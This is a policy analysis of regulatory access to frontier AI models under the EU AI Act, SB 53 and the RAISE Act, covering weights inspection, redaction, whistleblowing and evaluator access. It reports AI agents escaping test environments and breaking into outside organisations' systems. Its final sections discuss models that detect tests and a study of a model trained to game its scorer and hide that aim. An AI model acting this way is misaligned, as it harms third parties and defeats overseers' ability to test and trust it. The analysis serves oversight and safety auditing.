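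If the documents leave doubts about compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Office doesn't have to show that the provider's documents were insufficient before it investigates systemic risk.

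*Article 93* lets the Commission require a provider to meet its documentation and copyright duties, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can also require the provider to reduce that risk. The article does not make an evaluation a condition for a recall, although a court would probably expect strong evidence for such a drastic step. If the provider offers during a dialogue with the Commission to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and take no further action.

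*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed rules for evaluations and fines, allows the European Commission to take interim measures before formal proceedings begin. These can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs initial evidence of an infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

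### The maximum fine

The ceiling in *Article 101* is the one that also applies to public summaries: 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For the provider in the example:

3% × €20 billion = €600 million

The €15 million figure matters only to providers with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined 15% of that amount.

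The Act clearly sets the same maximum fine whether a provider intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, ignores a request for information, gives a misleading answer, fails to carry out a required measure or refuses access to its model. A provider therefore can't reduce its maximum fine by hiding evidence of a more serious breach. Commentators disagree about the maximum for refusing a request, perhaps because Article 99(5) sets a lower one for misleading information about AI systems.

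A provider might still decide that its weights are worth more than €600 million. The threat of losing the EU market is probably a stronger reason to cooperate than the fine.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

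### What the Commission can demand to see

Article 92 mentions access through an application programming interface (API), the connection through which another program sends a model inputs, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It does not mention weights. Regulation 2026/1755, in force since 10 August, is much more specific. The access may include:

- use of the model through an API;
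- internal access;
- the source code;
- the model weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state during an interaction.

A regulator's access may also include every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. If engineers can run a coding agent without its safety filters, officials can ask to do the same.

Article 92 never mentions weights, which gives a provider a fairly weak argument that the regulation goes further than the Act. But it gives access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and the weights are the main part of a model. The article's list of technical means is also open-ended.

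The Commission must specify in its decision which components it wants, by when and on what conditions. It can also set minimum speeds, so that a provider cannot technically comply while making access too slow to be useful. At ten prompts an hour, a test of 100,000 prompts would take more than a year. The provider must also remove any technical or other constraints that would materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can use these rules to avoid disruptions like those that the publishers suing OpenAI repeatedly complained of when they searched training data on its computers.

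The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. The Commission doesn't need weights to check whether a provider has written a copyright policy, but it has a much stronger case for requesting them if it suspects that the model's refusals hide a dangerous ability. A provider that considers a demand excessive can challenge the decision in the EU courts, but bringing a case does not by itself suspend the duty to comply.

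A provider that needs more time must ask before the deadline and give reasons. If the Commission wants live data from a system, it may invite the provider to suggest a way to share it. Providers normally send documents digitally, and the Commission treats a document that contains malware as not received. In the case of the coding agent, the evidence may include malicious code that the agent wrote, so the provider should agree with the Commission on a safe way to send it.

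### Duties of outside experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It normally finds them through an open call or a procurement procedure, and it may keep a standing list. It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It must also consider the expert's earlier work for the Commission and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract counts against an expert but does not automatically exclude them. Some flexibility is sensible because many people who can test the most advanced models have probably worked with the companies that make them. But this flexibility also makes the expert's independence depend heavily on the Commission's judgement.

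Experts must declare their interests and stay independent throughout the appointment. They must keep sensitive information confidential, protect it from alteration and make sure the Commission can still use it. The Commission must assess their security arrangements before appointing them. The EU treaty's duty of professional secrecy also applies to experts, even after their work ends.

A provider can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may end the appointment if new ties cast serious doubt on the expert's independence, if the expert stops protecting confidential information properly, or if the provider's objection proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria.

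### Identifying and justifying business secrets

The regulation has no exception that lets a provider withhold weights or code from the Commission because they are secret. Secrecy matters later, when the Commission decides who else may see the material.

Suppose the provider's training report names a company that sold it records of past cyberattacks, and the provider wants to keep the name secret. Once formal proceedings have begun, the Commission can require the provider to:

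1. identify the passage and the company whose secret it contains;
2. justify the claim for that particular document or passage;
3. supply a readable version with the name removed;
4. describe the missing information without revealing it, for example as "the name of a commercial data supplier".

If the provider does not do this in time, the Commission may treat the name as not confidential. A company therefore can't protect a 300-page report just by marking every page "trade secret".

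The Commission may reject a provider's claim of secrecy, or decide that an overriding interest justifies disclosing a real secret. It must then give the provider a week to object. If the provider objects, the Commission can issue a reasoned decision that sets a disclosure date at least a week away. This should give the provider time to ask a court to intervene.

These rules on identifying and justifying secrets apply only in proceedings that could lead to a fine. A provider may hand over thousands of pages during an earlier evaluation without having to justify any claim of secrecy in this way.

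### Who may see the full file

The provider under investigation has a right to see the evidence against it, and some of that evidence may contain other companies' secrets. A start-up that built a product on the coding agent might have complained to the AI Office and attached its own source code. The regulation gives different people different access:

| Reader | Access |
|---|---|
| The provider's own staff | Documents mentioned in the preliminary findings, with other people's secrets removed |
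| Named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts working for the provider | In principle, all the documents on the file without redactions, under terms that the Commission sets |
| The start-up that complained | A chance to comment before the Commission closes the case without a fine, but no right to the file |
| Researchers and the public | No right to the file |

The provider's outside advisers may not be its employees or pass what they read to anyone who has not signed the terms. If they join the provider or one of its competitors during the investigation or within three years after it ends, they must report the move and give assurances that they no longer have the documents. The Commission can require them to read the most sensitive material at the Commission's premises. These restrictions resemble the "outside lawyers only" label in American protective orders.

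Even these advisers cannot see the internal documents of the Commission and other authorities. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can also withhold or redact a document if the likely harm to the company that supplied it outweighs its importance to the provider's defence. The Commission may use redacted versions more widely when full access would cause disproportionate delay or work.

### Does Article 78 protect secrets or hide problems?

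Article 78 of the AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires everyone who applies the Act to protect confidential information, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risks and exercising their powers. They must protect it with effective cybersecurity measures and delete it as soon as they no longer need it.

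Gauci (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025) argues that this article lets secrecy obstruct scrutiny. Margoni and King view the article more favourably in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (2026). They describe a system in which a public authority mediates between secrecy and transparency, and the more sensitive the information, the fewer people receive it.

The 2026 regulation mostly supports Margoni and King on what the regulator can see. It allows the Commission to examine the weights themselves and lets the Commission, not the provider, decide disputed secrecy claims. Gauci's concern still partly applies, because a provider can use the words "strictly necessary" to argue for a narrower request. The Oxford post also describes a 2024 German competition case in which the Federal Supreme Court required disclosure to be "suitable, necessary, and appropriate". Under a similar test, the Commission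 would have to explain why it needs the weights, but a provider would not have an automatic right to refuse.

Gauci has a stronger case on what the public can see. The regulation does not require the Commission to publish evaluation results. If officials examine the coding agent's weights, find a weakness and settle the matter through talks, other companies that use the agent may never hear about it. The Commission would not have to disclose the evidence to anyone, so the provider might never have to justify keeping it secret.

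Article 78 does leave some room to inform people. It preserves the authorities' rights and duties to issue warnings, so confidentiality should not prevent the Commission from telling the public that a model is dangerous. It also makes an exception for cases covered by Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive, which protects people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. But without the test results behind a warning, an outside researcher would have difficulty checking whether the Commission was right.

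### The first formal requests

The Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* draws on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president responsible for technology, to describe what the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models. The questions covered how they protect their models and buildings so that neither people nor AI can steal the weights, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model after release. Virkkunen did not name the recipients.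 She said some providers had received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. These developers had not published the summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. The headline of Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) linked the requests to recent security incidents. Euractiv's account suggests this is misleading, because the figure of more than 30 refers to the copyright requests. The number of companies that had to answer security questions is not public.

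The word "simple" in the title may also mislead, because Article 91 obliges a provider to supply the information. Euractiv reports that the Commission can send a second request if a company does not answer the first, and that the company risks a fine if it does not answer the second. Article 101 does not mention a second request, so a provider would be unwise to ignore the first.

### Questions about the OpenAI and Anthropic agents

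In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of requests from the AI Office. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a recent Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office sent the requests after it judged the documents both companies had volunteered to be insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and monitoring. The August requests covered the same subjects, so these may well be the same ones.

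Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. Timing is likely to be one difficulty. Under Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to providers that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A provider could argue that a model in internal testing was not yet on the market. The Commission could answer that the incident reveals weaknesses in how the company manages the risks of models it already sells.

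Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that a Google Gemini model also entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test.

The Commission's public statements have been firmer than its actions. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a spokesman who said on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or "even recall AI models" in extreme cases. On 4 December, *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (Cyprus News Agency, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Anthropic and OpenAI could expect EU investigations. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations as early as that month.

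There appears to be no public record of the Commission using its power to inspect weights. The requests reported so far are for information, which is the usual first step. If an agent escapes, the Commission may be able to learn how from the agent's logs and the settings of the test environment. It would have a stronger reason to ask for the weights if the provider claimed to have fixed the model and officials wanted to test that claim thoroughly.

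### Source code of high-risk systems

Regulators have a narrower power over high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment software. National market surveillance authorities, which check that products comply with EU law, can use Article 74(13) to obtain a system's source code. The authority must make a reasoned request and must need the code to assess whether the system complies with the high-risk rules. It must also have exhausted tests and audits based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient.

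| | General-purpose models (Article 92) | High-risk systems (Article 74(13)) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | The Commission, through the AI Office | National authorities, or the AI Office for systems it supervises |
| What they can obtain | API access, source code, weights and hosting infrastructure | Source code |
| When | Documents are insufficient, or a systemic risk needs investigation | The code is necessary and other checks have failed |
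| Usable in practice | Since August 2026 | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

An authority investigating recruitment software would normally begin with Article 74(12), which gives it the system's documentation and its training and test data. It could then run test applications through the software. If the software ranked older applicants lower and the documents did not explain why, the authority could request the source code under Article 74(13). If the software used a neural network, the code might not explain the ranking either, and Article 74(13) doesn't mention weights.

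The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring. It postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The legislators gave two main reasons: technical standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

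The Omnibus did not amend Article 74(13). But the power is of little use before those dates, because an authority may request code only to check compliance with rules that do not yet apply. Even after that, a system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

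### The AI Office's new inspection powers

The Omnibus also expanded the AI Office's role. The Office now supervises most AI systems built on a general-purpose model made by the same provider or another company in its group. This would usually include a chatbot from a company that trains its own model. The Office also supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines.

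For these systems, the Office has the power to access source code under Article 74(13) and can order a company to provide access to a system and explain it. Officials can also enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They may need a judge's permission, and the police can help if the company resists. The articles on general-purpose models contain no similar power to enter premises. Even for chatbots, officials could not use this power to enter a data centre outside the EU, such as one in Texas.

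The Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on companies that obstruct an investigation of an AI system. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is about €2.7 million a day. Article 101 refers to periodic penalties for model providers but sets no rate. As the two laws are worded, the Office can therefore put steadier pressure on a company as the maker of a chatbot than as the maker of the model.

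These powers matter for rules that apply to chatbots today, such as the duty to tell users that they are talking to an AI. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes the AI Office's complaint tool, which anyone can use if they suspect a breach involving an AI system that the Office supervises. Companies that build on a general-purpose model have a separate channel for complaints about it, and people who work with the model's provider can use a confidential whistleblower tool. An independent researcher is in neither group, but may be able to complain about a chatbot that uses the model.

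### Finding enough staff

Evaluating weights requires people who can run and modify a very large model. The Omnibus requires the Commission to give the AI Office adequate resources, and its recitals call for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. It sets no staff number, so outsiders cannot use it to judge whether the Office has enough people for several evaluations at once.

The scientific panel has 60 independent experts. The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on the safety and control of AI systems, as its lead scientific adviser. Abate and the panel can help choose and interpret tests, but panel members are advisers rather than full-time inspectors, and an evaluation may require engineers to work with the provider's software for weeks.

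Computing power is another constraint. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Holding it in memory would require about 25 specialised chips with 80 gigabytes each, and a long series of tests would need more. The right to use the provider's hosting infrastructure is valuable partly because the Commission would not have to build a similar system.

### Protecting the weights during an inspection

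Working on the provider's computers is also safer, because a second copy held by the Commission or an expert would give thieves another place to attack. Someone could copy those 2 terabytes in about four and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Article 78 and the 2026 regulation require effective cybersecurity, but neither sets a specific standard for storing weights. The Commission should protect weights at least as well as it expects providers to, since its first requests asked them how they prevent theft.

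If the Commission tests a model on the provider's own machines, the provider could see the test questions and train the model to pass them. The regulation therefore lets the Commission require the provider to disable logging of the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

Disabling every log would create a different risk, because if an intruder stole an expert's password and copied the weights, nobody might notice. The words "as far as necessary" allow a compromise in which the provider stops recording prompts and answers but still records who logs in and how much data leaves the machines. The two sides could also limit outgoing data to a few gigabytes a day, which is plenty for test results. At 5 gigabytes a day, copying the whole model would take more than a year.

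## Publishing safety reports with parts withheld

The European Commission does not have to publish what it learns from a model's weights, so researchers and the public depend largely on what developers publish themselves. California, New York and the EU have each written rules under which developers of the most advanced models report on safety but can withhold some details.

### Three sets of rules

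The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or escaping control.

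New York's RAISE Act copies much of this. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act's text is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary. Providers of models with systemic risk can sign it and use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

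| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers publish | A framework, and a report on each new model with summaries of risk assessments and their results | The same, but the framework must explain the developer's methods "in detail" | Summaries of the framework and of each model report, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| What goes only to the authority | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months; critical safety incidents within 15 days | The same summaries; critical safety incidents within 72 hours | The full framework and model reports; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
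| Grounds for withholding from the public | The developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, national security, or compliance with federal or state law | The same | Keeping safeguards effective, or protecting sensitive commercial information |
| Must the developer justify each redaction? | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | Yes, with the same limit | No |
| How long it keeps the full version | Five years | Five years | Ten years after release for descriptions of the model, its tests and its safeguards; five years for incident records |

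The EU's AI Office sees far more than either state does. Under the measures reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory must give the Office its model report by the time the model goes on the market, and can redact it only where national security law requires. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials can judge the model's answers for themselves.

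Neither state law requires developers to send anyone the unredacted framework. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have given the attorney general access to the full safety protocol (the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*). Under SB 53, the attorney general would probably have to open an investigation or sue to see what a developer withheld. New York's new AI office may get more access, because it can make rules and the RAISE Act mentions requiring developers to send the office their frameworks.

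The public learns less under the EU Code, because a signatory doesn't have to mark what it removed or publish a summary for a model that is about as safe as one it has already assessed.

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of its annual revenue. New York can fine up to $3 million for repeat violations. Neither law sets a civil penalty for a smaller developer that redacts too much.

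Developers often license confidential information from suppliers, and Martinez, writing for a law review's website, points out that SB 53's redaction clause may not let them withhold it. The clause applies only to published documents, not those sent to the state, and its trade-secret ground covers only "the frontier developer's trade secrets". A supplier's trade secret might qualify under the separate ground of complying with the law, but information protected only by a confidentiality agreement has no obvious ground, because the agreement is a contract. A developer can usually avoid the problem by leaving the information out of its summary.

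### One test report under each set of rules

Suppose a large developer tests whether its new model can break into company networks. Its internal report contains six statements:

| Statement | Public version in California and New York | Public version under the EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The model took control of 14 of 40 simulated networks. | No ground for redaction | May appear only as a general description |
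| 2. The developer adds safeguards if the model succeeds on at least half. | No ground for redaction | May appear only as a general description |
| 3. An outside firm tested the model for ten days and got it to succeed on 19 of the 40. | Must disclose the firm's involvement; the law doesn't expressly require its score | May appear only as a general description |
| 4. Most successes used an unfixed flaw in a named backup program. | Can withhold the name and the flaw for public safety | Can leave out this level of detail |
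| 5. The model's safety filter misses requests written in a certain code. | Can withhold the code for public safety | Can remove it to keep the filter effective |
| 6. The developer improved the model's score with exercises from a named supplier. | Can withhold the name if it is a trade secret | Can remove it as sensitive commercial information |

A signatory to the EU Code would have to give the AI Office the substance of all six, because the full report covers test results, how the developer got the best performance from the model, the weaknesses of its safeguards and any available reports from outside evaluators.

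From the first two statements alone, a reader can tell that the test does not clearly show the model is below the developer's threshold of 50%. The model succeeded on 35% of the networks, but with only 40 networks, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 50%. The reader could not work this out if the developer published "35%" without the number of networks.

The third statement matters even more because the outside firm's score was within one network of the threshold. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both prohibit materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that published its own score and hid the firm's would be taking a serious legal risk.

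The last three statements show a weakness in the state laws, which require only summaries of the assessments. A developer could write a summary that never mentions the backup program, the filter or the supplier, and would then have no redactions to justify. A published report with no redactions may therefore withhold more than one with many.

### Recognising excessive redaction

SB 53 and the RAISE Act allow only redactions that are "necessary" for one of the permitted reasons. A reader can't see the hidden text but can look for these signs:

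- **The developer has hidden a result.** Attackers may learn a lot from the method behind a score, but they seldom learn much from the score itself.
- **The reason would fit any passage.** "Removed for security" explains almost nothing. "We removed the name of a program because its maker has not yet fixed a flaw" tells readers what is missing and why.
- **Similar information is already public.** The developer may have published it for an earlier model, or a competitor may have done so.
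- **The conclusion depends on the missing passage.** If a report calls a risk low and hides the only evidence for this, readers have to take the developer's word for it.
- **The reason has expired.** Once the maker of the backup program has fixed the flaw and customers have installed the update, the developer can restore the passage.

The contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists one appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]". Readers can tell from this entry that material was withheld, but not what subject it covers.

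An outside reviewer who has read both the redacted and unredacted versions of a report can provide a better check. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, read both versions of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risk and found the redactions "justified on balance by publicly-stated rationales" (METR, 2025). Anthropic also shared with METR an unredacted report on its Claude Opus 4.6 model (METR, 2026). A third review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), drew on five passages missing from the public report and on answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to indicate where nonpublic evidence influenced its conclusions, so that readers would know which ones they can't check for themselves.

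This is good evidence that Anthropic's redactions in the sabotage report were mostly reasonable, but the method depends on the developer agreeing to it and can't reveal what the developer overlooked. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's February report had not considered the platforms on which contractors rate its models' answers. Redaction marks could not have alerted readers to this omission. Anthropic corrected it in August and raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low".

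### When transparency causes real harm

SB 53 followed *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested in September 2024. The report argues that developers could reveal much more before having to sacrifice privacy, security or trade secrets. It cites an index in which 14 major developers scored an average of only 31% for transparency about reducing risks.

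They think privacy is rarely a good reason to withhold safety information, because most of it concerns no identifiable person. The exceptions are a company's internal training data and detailed records of how people use its models. They say a developer can usually publish general descriptions of a security risk, but should report specific weaknesses to whoever can fix them before publishing them. On trade secrets, they argue that publishing what competitors already know does a developer little harm, and that more sensitive information can go to the government if the government keeps it secure.

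This view supports publishing both scores and the threshold for the network test. The developer should tell the maker of the backup program about the flaw before anyone else, and could give the supplier's name to a regulator.

The trade secret test is sensible but hard for a developer to apply alone, because it may not know what its competitors know. A regulator that receives full reports from several companies can notice when three of them claim the same technique as a secret. The AI Office can do this, but California can't because it receives only summaries and incident reports. The argument for sharing secrets with government also relies heavily on good government security, which Bommasani and colleagues assume but do not establish.

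They also discuss the objection that transparency can become a substitute for safety, which some scholars call "transparency washing". They answer that publication lets journalists, researchers and officials act on what they learn, especially if the government plans in advance how it will use the information. This answer is only partly convincing for SB 53. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only makes developers explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk. A developer could honestly publish a weak framework, but it must then follow that framework or face a penalty, so publication has some force.

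Developers disagree about how burdensome disclosure is. Anthropic wrote in response to a draft of the California report that transparency can be "low-cost, high-impact" when done thoughtfully. xAI takes a much less favourable view of compulsory disclosure in its lawsuit over AB 2013.

### Employees who report withheld information

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco discovers that her employer left out the outside firm's score to make the model look safer. She has signed a confidentiality agreement, and the score may be a trade secret.

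A federal law, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), gives a person immunity under federal and state trade secret law if they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They can also include it in a court filing under seal. Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees and contractors. If they don't, they can't claim extra damages or legal fees from that employee or contractor under the federal trade secrets act.

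The immunity does not cover telling a journalist, and it refers to trade secret claims but not breach of contract claims. It also may not end a lawsuit quickly. In *Unum v. Loftus* (2016), a federal court in Massachusetts let an employer's case continue against an employee who had given company documents to his lawyer, because he had not yet established the facts he needed for immunity.

SB 53 also protects employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Developers may not prevent such reports by contract or retaliate against employees who make them. If an employee shows that a report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear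 and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report.

These protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If the engineer works on training speed, she would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects reports of suspected violations of law. Bommasani and colleagues had warned that releasing a model against a company's own safety policy might not break any law. SB 53 makes section 1102.5 more useful to her because it prohibits large developers from breaking their own frameworks or misleading the public about catastrophic risk.

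New York's final act has no whistleblower protections of its own, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes. Employees there depend on the federal immunity and the state's general labour law.

In the EU, Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive requires courts to dismiss a trade secret claim against someone who revealed misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. The article also covers free expression, so unlike the American immunity, it can protect a disclosure to the press. But the person may have to persuade a court afterwards that the disclosure qualified. The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects employees and contractors against retaliation, and a confidentiality agreement cannot waive its protections. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the directive to breaches of that Act. The directive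 covers public disclosures only in limited cases, such as when an authority has failed to act or the danger is imminent.

The experts who led drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter had recommended a dedicated reporting channel at the AI Office, with anonymous communication and clear rules on trade secrets. The Office opened its whistleblower tool in November 2025. It accepts anonymous reports, and officials can send follow-up questions through the same encrypted system.

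The tool lets people report but does not itself grant immunity, which matters most to people outside the EU. If the San Francisco engineer sends the missing score to the AI Office, she is not reporting to a "federal, state or local" official in the United States or to a recipient permitted by SB 53. Her employer could sue her in California under the confidentiality agreement. Reporting to California's attorney general is safer, but SB 53 authorises the attorney general to pass employees' reports only to American authorities. The AI Office, which has the full model report and could check the score, might therefore never receive it.

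Outside evaluators are in a similar position. SB 53 does not protect the firm that scored 19 out of 40, although its staff could use the federal immunity to report a suspected violation to an American official. A contract that lets evaluators report serious dangers to named regulators would remove much of the doubt, and developers and evaluators should agree on it before testing begins.

### Federal attempts to override the state laws

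Congress could replace the California and New York rules before anyone tests their redaction clauses in court. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the bill would freeze state laws on AI development and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

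In September, senators were negotiating another bill. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Neither proposal appears to have become law by early December 2026. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself.

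An override might not reduce scrutiny, since auditors who visit twice a year could see more than California does now. But the public could lose the published frameworks, the explanations of redactions and SB 53's protections for employees unless Congress included equivalents in the federal law. SB 53 already allows California to accept federal incident reporting in place of its own if the federal rules are at least as strict, but this option does not cover the published safety reports.

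## Judging whether the access is enough to assess safety

When a safety report states that outside experts tested a model and found no serious danger, the reader needs to know what the experts could examine. Ten days of sending questions to a chatbot can support some conclusions but not others. Three steps help to judge whether an evaluator had enough access:

1. State the safety question narrowly enough for a result to answer it.
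2. Name the evidence that would answer it, and the least access that would produce that evidence.
3. Identify what stands in the way, which may be a law that forbids the access, a right to refuse it, or a shortage of staff, money or reliable tests.

People who skip the first two steps often demand the most secret material. Someone who suspects a recruitment program of rejecting older applicants may ask for its weights, although a few thousand of its past decisions would be far more useful.

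### Testing for a dangerous capability

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can break into a hospital's network. The evaluator needs evidence of the best performance a skilled, persistent attacker could get from the model, including one who has bypassed its safeguards.

If the model breaks into a realistic copy of the network in a black-box test, it has the capability. If it fails, it may lack the skill, but it may also have refused to try, or the evaluator may have written poor prompts. Even 100 failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of up to about 3%. At a rate of just 0.3%, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

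The evaluator can learn more from a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and from retraining the model on successful attacks. White-box access also provides gradients, which measure how a small change to the input or the weights would alter the answer. A program can use them to search for prompts that defeat the safeguards, while a black-box tester mostly has to guess.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues made this case in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They also wanted auditors to see related material, such as the model's documentation, its training methods and the developer's test results, to help them design better tests. They argued that auditors should disclose what access they had, because an audit's findings depend so heavily on it.

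Practice has changed slowly since then. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, most evaluators in December 2025 still had the same access as ordinary users. A few government institutes had seen more, including internal documents and the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems that developers fixed before release. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models. These examples suggest that outside testing finds real faults, but they don't show how many of those faults a black-box test would have missed.

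*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance for audits. It describes the lowest level as the peak of current practice, and METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report as one of the first audits to reach it. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to audit at either of the top two levels.

The legal obstacle to a capability test is usually the developer's right to deny access. If a developer does so, the European Commission can order access for itself under Regulation 2026/1755, but an independent evaluator cannot. The evaluator may not need a copy of the weights, though. They could probably answer most capability questions using a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests and that they can retrain through a controlled interface.

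### Detecting a model that recognises the test

A model may behave well in a test because it has detected signs that it is being tested. To check this, an evaluator can run the same task in an artificial setting and a realistic one. In the artificial version, the model works for "Example Company" and finds a password file in plain view. In the realistic version, it works among the untidy files of an ordinary office. If the model misuses the password in 2 of 1,000 artificial runs and 20 of 1,000 realistic ones, the artificial test understates the danger. But if it misuses the password twice in each version, the evaluator can't tell whether the model behaves consistently or detected both tests.

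White-box access can help an evaluator separate these explanations. The evaluator looks for a pattern of internal activity that appears in tests but not in ordinary conversations, suppresses it, and reruns the test. Anthropic's researchers did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and reported that suppressing some of these patterns made misbehaviour more frequent. Since suppression can also damage a model in unrelated ways, an evaluator should also suppress irrelevant patterns and compare the results.

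In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the program that scored its answers, and to conceal that aim. They then tested how much access matters by asking four teams to investigate the model without telling them what was wrong. The three teams with the weights and training data found the hidden aim, but the fourth, which had only black-box access, did not.

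The experiment involved only one model and four teams, and the successful teams had both the weights and the data, so it can't show which helped more. It is still fairly strong evidence against relying on black-box access for this question. An evaluator who asks only for the weights might miss the more useful of the two.

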